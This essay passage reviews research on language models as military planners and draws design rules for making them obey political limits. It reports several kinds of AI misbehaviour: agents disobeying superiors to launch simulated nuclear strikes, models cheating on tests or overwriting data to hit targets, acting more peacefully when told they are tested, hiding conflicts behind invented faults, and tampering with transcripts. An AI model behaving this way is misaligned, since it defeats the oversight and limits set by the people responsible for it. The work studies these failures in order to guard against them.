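Most of the research concerns escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Rivera and colleagues, tested five models in simulated crises. In each game, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The games began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each version ten times. They scored every action for escalation, from −2 for actions such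 as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model not trained using human ratings of its answers. All five models are now several generations old.

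Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that much of this depended on the set-up. They repeated the peaceful version of the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little training against harmful answers. In separate tests, they varied its temperature, which controls how random the output is, and added a few dozen words to the roughly 1,800-word prompt. They ran each version ten times.

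| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to balance objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Escalation fell substantially when the model was asked, before choosing an action, to write out how it might reduce the risk. Giving it information about escalation made little difference. The request also eliminated nuclear actions, but there had been only about six in the ten unmodified games, and they could all have come from one or two games. Some escalation remained in every version.

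Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results suggest that the earlier findings partly resulted from settings that any user can change. But, as they acknowledge, they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A lower average level of escalation also doesn't show that a model would keep to a limit. Johnson wanted no unauthorised strikes near China, so halving their number would still have violated his restriction.

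Newer models still vary a great deal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Jensen and Reynolds work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and several of their co-authors work at Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. The researchers changed which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

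In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its responses. It also had the highest rate of choosing not to escalate, at 58%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a good adviser might also expect different countries to act differently.

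The inconsistency is a bigger problem for a planning staff. On 57% of the escalation prompts, at least one of the five identical runs gave a different answer. The differences may often have been small, such as a conventional threat instead of a conventional attack, and at least four of the five runs agreed on about two-thirds of prompts. The researchers also ran every model at a temperature of 1, and Elbaum and Panter found that their model's scores varied much less at low temperatures. Still, a staff that asks only once would not know whether the answer was typical.

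Three models made more nuclear recommendations when given a sentence about a threat to the country's survival, followed by one raising a nuclear strike as a possibility. A staff officer could therefore influence the advice just by describing the crisis in more alarming terms.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models on both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action had been replaced was told.

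No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models did reduce the violence under pressure. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, contrary to what the advocates of gradualism expected in 1965. Deadlines also changed the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but three-quarters of those with deadlines, and Payne describes it as changing from apparent passivity to a readiness to use strategic nuclear weapons.

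This matters for limited war because Osgood expected such wars to end in a bargain. A planner that never suggests settling for less than its side's original aims would leave out how most of them end. But 21 games is a small sample, and every game produced a winner, which may have left less room for compromise than a real crisis would. The models also played heads of government, with no political superior whose limits they could obey or break, so Payne's games tested escalation and bargaining but not obedience.

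### Whether models keep to the law

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to study targets. Six unnamed countries fought an air war over 14 turns, each taking up to three of 30 possible actions per turn. Three models each played 30 games, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

Drinkall counted strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, which the law forbids attacking. He also counted strikes on dual-use targets, such as ports, bridges and power stations, which both armies and civilians use. Attacks on these are lawful only in some circumstances.

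| Model | Games with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The first column needs careful reading because one civilian strike by any of the six countries counted as a breach, and together they could take up to 252 actions in a game. Even for Llama, civilian strikes made up less than 2% of that maximum. A commander could not accept that rate for attacks on hospitals, but it is low enough that a short trial could easily miss the problem. The region made no clear difference.

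Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each strike, based on similar attacks in real wars, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 early in the games to 27.7 late in them. This resembles Betts's finding that American officers wanted more force than civilians did once fighting had begun, but the causes may be quite different, since each turn's prompt included a summary of recent attacks.

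The dual-use strikes are the most useful part of the study for a comparison with Vietnam, because Johnson's limits protected many dual-use targets. The models chose similar numbers of these targets, with no statistically significant differences, even though Gemini had a much better record than Llama on civilian targets. A good score for legal compliance is therefore a poor guide to how a planner would treat targets a president might want to spare for political reasons, such as those in Haiphong.

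*WARBENCH* (2026) tested more recent models on military scenarios with legal constraints. Compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model built for portable devices. Models that identified the constraints more often also complied more often, and the paper concludes that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint rather than knowingly breaking it. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may be better at both identifying constraints and following them. If the paper's conclusion is right, clearer instructions might prevent many violations. A political limit could be easier for a model to notice than a legal one because someone has to write it down. It could also be harder to apply, because a model can't work out from general legal knowledge that a president has closed a strip along a particular border.

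Models that refused more prompts did not necessarily comply with the law more often when they answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3% of the prompts and complied in 85.0% of those it answered, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer, about one in twelve, and complied more often. These refusals give some support to the worry of the majority on the Washington appeals court that a model might refuse at a critical moment. However, the prompts may have been harder than ordinary staff work, and the military versions of such models may behave differently.

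*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) came somewhat closer to testing political limits because it included the rules of engagement, where leaders put many of those limits. It tested 21 commercial models for accuracy and refusals on 519 prompts drawn from those rules, the law of war and the Defense Department's ethics regulation, and reported what it calls critical gaps. Even a perfect score would mostly show that a model knew the rules, which doesn't ensure that it would follow them. General Lavelle knew his rules well but still ordered strikes that the Joint Chiefs said had broken them.

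### Models that know they are being tested

All of these results come from tests, and models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war. He set the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each to high or low, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The two versions produced 12,800 judgments in total.

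The extra sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.72 to 7.29. The figure fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.83 to almost zero.

The reasons behind the answers also seemed to change. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the models, whereas civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 when the sentence was included. The statistics suggest that this shift happened mostly because success and public support came to matter less. The evidence that civilian deaths mattered more, relative to everything else, was mixed.

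The added sentence mentions both a test and human values, so it may have alerted the models that they were being tested, or it may have worked as an instruction. Chupilkin's design can't separate the two effects, and he does not claim that any model was hiding its real preferences. Either way, a laboratory that tells a model what it is checking may get a more peaceful answer than a staff officer would get from the same facts. A war game that looks artificial might have a similar effect, but this experiment did not test that.

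His question bears most closely on escalation. A national leader deciding whether to start a war has no orders to follow, so the ratings can't show whether a model would keep to limits once a war had begun. A similar comparison would be worth making for obedience, since a model might respect a border strip when the prompt mentions a test but cross it when the prompt mentions only the mission.

### Orders, constraints and performance targets

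Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed!*, tested obedience more directly by placing agents in simulated situations where a catastrophic action was possible. They found that the agents could disobey instructions and a superior's commands. Fujimoto and Benz report that the study covered 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, and that agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning often increased the risks. Xu and colleagues think such behaviour can arise when developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest and those aims conflict.

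This result shows that a language model can disobey a direct order about the use of force, which none of the escalation scores could show. It is much weaker evidence of how often a current model would break an ordinary restriction. A nuclear strike is a far more serious breach than bombing inside a ten-mile circle, but the simulations may have created far more pressure than a planning staff would face, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

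Tests outside war games suggest that ordinary pressure to perform can be enough to make models break constraints. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues gave agents tasks with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each task, the agent was told outright to achieve the result, while in the other it was only under pressure to score well, so any violation was more clearly its own choice. Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models had rates of 25% or more.

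When asked later, some models rated actions they had taken under pressure as unethical. They could apparently recognise the problem but had gone ahead anyway, whereas *WARBENCH* attributes violations mostly to models missing the constraint. Clearer wording would help when a model misses the constraint, but probably not when it can already recognise the problem. The lowest violation rate was zero, however, so performance pressure does not make violations inevitable.

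Vietnam offers a human comparison. The Army judged its progress partly by counts of enemy dead, which most of Kinnard's generals thought were often inflated. An AI planner scored on supplies destroyed could likewise gain by reading Johnson's border strip as narrowly as possible. But the constraints in this benchmark concerned ethics, law and safety. An agent might take a president's political limit more seriously than these because it is an order, or less seriously because breaking it may not seem wrong.

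A test closer to Vietnam would forbid strikes on a lawful and valuable target and give the planner a political reason for the ban, such as keeping China out of the war. It would also reward the planner for cutting the enemy's supplies. The researchers would count the plans that openly included the forbidden target, and separately count those that reached it another way, such as by relabelling it or proposing a nearby strike likely to damage it.

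Training could also influence how a planner treats political limits. Drinkall lists Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI has adapted for strategic planning and generating courses of action. If developers train such a model on officers' memoirs and staff-college papers, it may learn the tied-hands argument along with the tactics. The experiments described here score the actions and answers that models choose, so they can't show whether this happens. A simple check would be to ask both the adapted model and the original why the United States lost in Vietnam, and compare their answers. A model that attributed the defeat to Johnson's restrictions might still obey the limits it was given. Admiral Sharp blamed those restrictions too, but during his command he mostly asked permission to bomb more and obeyed when it was refused.

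## Designing a planner that accepts political limits

How an AI planner treats a political limit depends partly on how its developers score plans. Suppose a president wants to force an enemy to sign an agreement, but a powerful neighbour might join the enemy. The staff has three plans. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of a wider war | Score on success alone | Score if a wider war costs 1,000 |
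|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.40 | 0.02 | 40 | 20 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.15 | 55 | −95 |
| Unrestricted | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | −330 |

Suppose a planner scores plans only on success, which is worth 100 points, and ranks the unrestricted plan first with a score of 70. If the president then allows only the limited plan, the best available score falls to 40. The limit looks like a loss of 30 points because the score leaves out what the president gained in return. The tied-hands argument often has the same gap, since it includes how the restrictions hurt the war effort but not the wars they may have prevented.

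The last column subtracts 1,000 points times the chance of a wider war. With this penalty, the limited plan ranks first and the other two score well below zero.

This ranking depends on how bad a wider war would be. Moving from the limited plan to the middle one adds 15 points of expected success and 0.13 to the chance of a wider war, so the middle plan scores higher only if the penalty assigned to a wider war is less than about 115 (15 ÷ 0.13). If the penalty is below 60, the unrestricted plan is best. If it is above 2,000, even the limited plan scores below zero, and the president should stay out, assuming that staying out scores zero. Two advisers could agree on every probability and still recommend different plans because they set different penalties. Setting the penalty is a political judgment, so political leaders should do it, not the engineers.

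The history of the Vietnam War can't show how an AI planner would behave, and most of the relevant experiments involve coding or office work. The design rules below are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

### Fixed limits and prices

Developers can build in a limit as a fixed constraint, which removes every plan that breaks it before the planner compares the rest. They can set a penalty for breaking it, like the 1,000 points in the example. Or they can write it into a language model's instructions. Constraints and penalties both come from constrained optimization, the mathematics of finding the best solution that meets stated requirements.

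A penalty is easy to add to ordinary training, and it lets the planner make trade-offs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that it is often the wrong choice for a requirement that nobody is supposed to trade away. They point out that sometimes no penalty gives the desired result. Suppose the middle plan's chance of success were 0.45. A president willing to accept a 0.15 risk of a wider war would choose it over the limited plan. But the unrestricted plan would score highest at any penalty below about 79, and the limited plan would score highest at any penalty above that. A rule allowing a risk of up to 0.15 would select the middle plan.

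Their objection about accountability matters more for political limits. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In the original example, an engineer who cut the penalty from 1,000 to 100 would move the planner from the limited plan to the middle one, and the president might never hear of it.

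A penalty also makes the planner's obedience depend on its own estimates. With a penalty of 1,000, the middle plan beats the limited plan if the planner puts the middle plan's risk of a wider war below 0.035 instead of at 0.15. A very high penalty reduces this problem, but *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that large penalties can make a system overly conservative. Nixon had the same complaint about his commanders in 1972.

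Software can also adjust the penalty for violations during training, raising it when violations exceed the permitted level and lowering it when they fall below. Ramirez and colleagues tried this on a task with a 70 percent target. None of the fixed penalties they tested hit the target, while the adjustable penalty did so across a wide range of settings. But *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling systems, points out that this method limits the average violation, not the violation at each step, so a planner could stay within the limit on average and still send one strike in a thousand into China.

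The heating study also describes a method closer to what Johnson needed. Before the system acts, software changes the proposed action, if necessary, to one that a model predicts will meet the requirement. For a circle around Hanoi, a map could replace the predictive model, and a simple program could reject any plan with a target inside the circle.

Fixed constraints fail in other ways. The program checks only what someone wrote down, so a planner might propose a target just outside the circle or give a forbidden one a different label. Pilots also stray, which is one reason to make a border strip 25 miles deep. A limit on risk, such as "no more than a 5 percent chance of Chinese intervention", is harder to enforce than a line on a map, because the planner's own estimate may be the only measure of compliance. Constraints can also, in combination, rule out every plan.

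Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences. A president who would like to spare a bridge could attach a penalty to striking it. But if he has forbidden strikes near China, the planner should treat that as a constraint.

### Limits in words

Staff officers will probably give language models most of their limits in words. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested how models behave when written instructions leave a conflict unresolved. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when every test passed.

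Two Claude models never broke the rules. The other five broke them in 65 to 100 percent of runs, mostly by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required. In 97 percent of these cases the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30 percent of the reports explained it clearly.

The researchers then added one sentence saying that the specification took priority, that the model should leave the faulty test failing and explain why, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. With that sentence, no model broke the rules in 280 runs. They added this test after seeing the main results, and because the sentence did several things at once, nobody can say which part worked. The result still suggests that a staff should tell a planner plainly that the limit comes before the target list, and that a plan which misses its objective is an acceptable answer.

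Evidence from larger tasks is less encouraging. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, set similar traps in short programming problems and in large software projects with many files:

| Task and model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems, GPT-5 | Stricter wording | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems, o3 | Stricter wording | Over 85% | 33% |
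| Large projects, GPT-5 | Stricter wording | 66% | 54% |
| Large projects, Claude Opus 4.1 | Stricter wording | 55% | 50% |
| Large projects, GPT-5 | Option to stop and call a human | 54% | 9% |
| Large projects, o3 | Option to stop and call a human | 49% | 12% |

Strict wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made little difference in the large projects, which resemble a war plan more closely. A formal way to stop and ask for help reduced its cheating there much more, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

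War plans also come with many rules at once, and Johnson's list of bombing rules was long. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

Models can also invent reasons why a limit doesn't apply. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* describes an agent that had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a medical trial but found only 30. It labeled the laboratory results of the other 25 as probable "data entry errors" and overwrote them. A planner short of targets could similarly reclassify a protected power station as a barracks.

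Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of the same benchmark, but those runs covered only 40 scenarios, so the researchers could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 9 percent. Newer models had higher violation rates than older ones in four model families and lower rates in five, so a staff would have to repeat its tests with every new version.

Together, these results suggest explaining a limit in words and using separate software to enforce any part of it that can be put on a map or in a list.

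### Why a planner might resist correction

Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five standard criteria. The system must shut down when told to, must not stop people from pressing the off switch, and must not try to get itself switched off. Any systems it creates must also obey shutdown commands, and it must otherwise do its job.

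A political limit raises a problem similar to that of an off switch, because someone with authority takes away an option that would raise the planner's score. In the example, a planner scored on success alone gains 30 points if the president lifts the limit. A briefing that raises the chance of that by ten percentage points therefore adds three points to its expected score. The planner has this incentive to lobby even if nobody programmed it to do so. If its score also subtracts 1,000 points for a wider war, the incentive disappears, since the planner would choose the limited plan even without the limit.

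*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that if a system treats its goal as settled and gives no value to being corrected, a human power to override that goal lowers its expected score. Giving the system a benevolent goal doesn't fully solve the problem, because it might have good reason not to harm its overseers and still arrange things so that they never use their veto. A planning model could leave the president's authority intact but offer him only options that made the political limit look absurd.

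Clark's argument is theoretical, and he accepts that it shows an incentive exists but not how strong it is. Researchers also disagree about how many real systems treat their goals as settled. A system that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to defer to a reasonably rational human. That reason would be a fragile basis for obeying a president, because it would weaken whenever the planner estimated that he was wrong.

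Nayebi proves that no single reward can guarantee all five criteria in the class of problems he studies. He proposes separate goals in strict order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on a higher goal. A planner built this way would put the political limit and honest reporting above success. Its deference has to be limited to accepting the president's decision, and shouldn't extend to shaping estimates to please him.

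### State the purpose and report the cost

Whoever sets a limit should tell the planner what the limit is for. A planner told only to keep strikes 25 miles from the border might suggest jamming Chinese radar from 30 miles away. If it is also told that the limit is meant to keep China out of the war, it can flag the jamming as a problem.

But a planner that knows a limit's purpose can also use it as an excuse to cross the limit. One model in Ozer and Nti's experiment edited a file it had been told not to touch, reasoning that the ban was for "the normal case". The planner should use the purpose to extend a limit to cases nobody foresaw, but never to justify crossing it. A staff could test this by giving the planner evidence that the danger from China had passed. The planner should then ask the president to reconsider and keep to the limit in the meantime.

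Leaders won't always want to write down their reasons for a limit. Some of Johnson's reasons were domestic, and an enemy who obtained a written record of them would learn what the president feared. A planner must therefore also obey a limit that comes without a reason.

A limit built into an AI planner can't reassure a foreign government that can't inspect the planner. Fujimoto and Benz describe how arms inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical, and note that nobody has a comparable way to verify what an AI system will do. A president who wants the Chinese government to know about a limit still has to tell them.

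The planner should also report how much a political limit would harm its chance of success. The Joint Chiefs did not press their objections on Johnson, and a planner that never mentioned the drawbacks of a restriction would repeat their mistake. But it should report the benefits too. If a limit cuts the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.40 and the chance of a wider war from 0.40 to 0.02, the planner should report both effects together, repeat them when someone asks or the estimates change, and otherwise work on the best plan the limit allows.

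Telling a model not to lobby is unlikely to be enough. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a choice between activities and found that their stated preferences influenced what they chose. The models almost never disclosed this in their answers to users, and some answers suggested that the selection was random when the reasoning showed that it was deliberate. A commander who reads only the finished briefing could similarly miss the influence of a planner's preferences.

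### Compare advice with and without the limit

A staff can test a planner for slanted advice by describing the same operation to it twice. Both descriptions list the same targets and leave out a port, but only one mentions that the president has forbidden strikes on the port. The forces and the enemy's knowledge are the same in both, so the chance of success should be too. If the planner estimates that chance at 0.40 without the ban mentioned and 0.30 with it, it is marking the plan down because of the limit. The staff should make the same comparison for the chance of a wider war, because a planner could also weaken the case for a limit by understating that risk.

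*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes further checks that don't require knowing the right answer. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. An event also can't be more likely than another event it implies. For example, the planner's forecasts are inconsistent if it gives the enemy a higher chance of signing within six months than within a year.

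Models often fail such checks. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios. On average, the two answers added up to 4 to 17 points more than 100 percent for 14 models, and 5 to 8 points less for the other two, both Claude models. The paper calls the first pattern optimism and the second pessimism, but its score is only the sum of the two answers minus 100. Failing this check is a reason to doubt a planner's estimates, but a planner that gave a hopeless plan a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure would pass.

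Elsewhere in the paper, a single favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points in the two models tested. In a test of five models, estimates moved the wrong way between 27 and 47 percent of the time as the evidence grew stronger. A ten-point gap between one pair of estimates could therefore come from wording alone. The staff would need many differently worded pairs, plus some that replaced the ban with an irrelevant sentence. They should worry if mentioning a ban kept pushing the estimates in the same direction.

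This comparison would still miss a planner that gives honest estimates for each plan it lists but leaves out the plan that makes the limit look sensible. The staff should therefore add some options of its own, including staying out of the war.

### Fix who may lift the limit, and record it

General Lavelle had several superiors who wanted different things. An AI planner in the same position would need to know whose word counted.

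*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a question of governance as well as technology. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's orders. For a planner, the president or the defense secretary could name the offices that may change each limit. A change should take effect only after the software has confirmed who ordered it and recorded the old rule, the new rule, the time and the reason. The record can be secret. If Nixon's secret order of February 1972 had been recorded this way, investigators could have separated the strikes he had authorised from those he hadn't.

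In Afghanistan, Petraeus had to forbid subordinates to add restrictions without his approval, which suggests that letting just anyone tighten a limit is unsafe. The planner should record tighter rules as well as looser ones, and show who added them.

The planner must not be able to alter the limits or the record. When Zhong and colleagues let models read the tests but not change them, cheating fell among models that mainly cheated by editing tests, but others found different ways to cheat. Ozer and Nti cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigation found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts, and at least 20 percent of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. A separate computer should therefore keep the record.

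### Say before the war when the aim is out of reach

Under Weinberger's second and third tests, a government should commit enough force for its objective or not fight. A planner can apply the same idea to limits. Suppose the president in the example wants at least an even chance of success and no more than a 0.05 risk of a wider war. None of the three plans meets both conditions. The planner should report this before the war starts and list the choices: lower the aim, accept more risk, find another plan or stay out.

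McNamara's June 1967 memorandum came close to such a warning about the bombing of the North, but the bombing had already gone on for more than two years.

Current models differ greatly in how readily they admit that a demand is impossible. In a test from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, models had to write without using a particular letter. In 443 of its 493 failures, GPT-5.2 explained that the task couldn't be done. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 1 of 288, and several open models almost never did. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) describes a worse response. When customer-service and similar agents could not satisfy all their instructions, some invented technical faults or policy restrictions and hid the real conflict. A planner that blamed missing satellite data when the obstacle was the president's own limit would mislead him about what he could change.

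The best evidence that developers can improve this is that giving models the option to stop and call a human worked well in *ImpossibleBench*. But deciding that a war aim is out of reach takes more judgment than spotting a contradictory test. The president should set the minimum acceptable chance of success before seeing the plans. Otherwise a planner, or the officers using it, could claim that any unwelcome limit makes success impossible, much as an inflated troop estimate can stop an operation. The comparison of plans with and without the limit would help catch this.

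### Objections

A planner that accepts limits could make unwinnable wars easier to start. Presidents have found it hard to overrule generals who say an attack will fail, and a machine that turns any set of restrictions into a plan would remove some of that resistance. Nayebi's proof that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good supports this worry. His design guarantees a net benefit only if the human always stops the system when stopping would be better. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which proposes making responsiveness to human control an AI's only goal, says that this approach needs careful governance to prevent misuse.

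A warning that the aim is out of reach resolves this objection only if someone acts on it. Johnson went to war without answering Taylor's questions about strategy, and he could have ignored a computer's warning too. Sending the warning to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces would make it harder to ignore, although a president might then avoid asking the planner whether the aim is achievable.

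The leader's limit may also be wrong. In the example, if the unrestricted plan's real risk of a wider war were below 0.05, that plan would beat the limited one even with a penalty of 1,000 for a wider war. Parks believed that Johnson had exaggerated the danger in roughly this way. A planner with better information should report it, and the president should listen.

Letting the planner cross the limit on its own judgment would be far riskier. If no plan carried any danger of a wider war, obeying the limit would lose 30 points. If the original estimates were right, crossing it would score −330 instead of 20, a loss of 350. The planner would have to be more than 92 percent sure that there was no danger before crossing had the better expected score. That figure would fall if a wider war were counted as less harmful, but the planner would still have no authority to take the risk on the country's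 behalf.

Human staff could also remove the limits. An officer who thinks a restriction is killing pilots can delete a sentence from the prompt, describe the crisis in more alarming terms or run the planner until it produces the answer he wants. Elbaum and Panter changed their model's behaviour by adding fewer than 50 words, so users could remove such a safeguard just as easily. Keeping the limits outside the prompt, printing them on every plan and having another office check the targets would all make this harder, but an officer could still draft the plan with a different program.

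Records would make such evasion easier to detect, but Feaver's model of delegation suggests that detection does little if the president won't punish anyone. Ozer and Nti found something similar in software. When they told models that a human auditor would review every change, one model cheated much less and another somewhat less, but three others cheated about as often as before.
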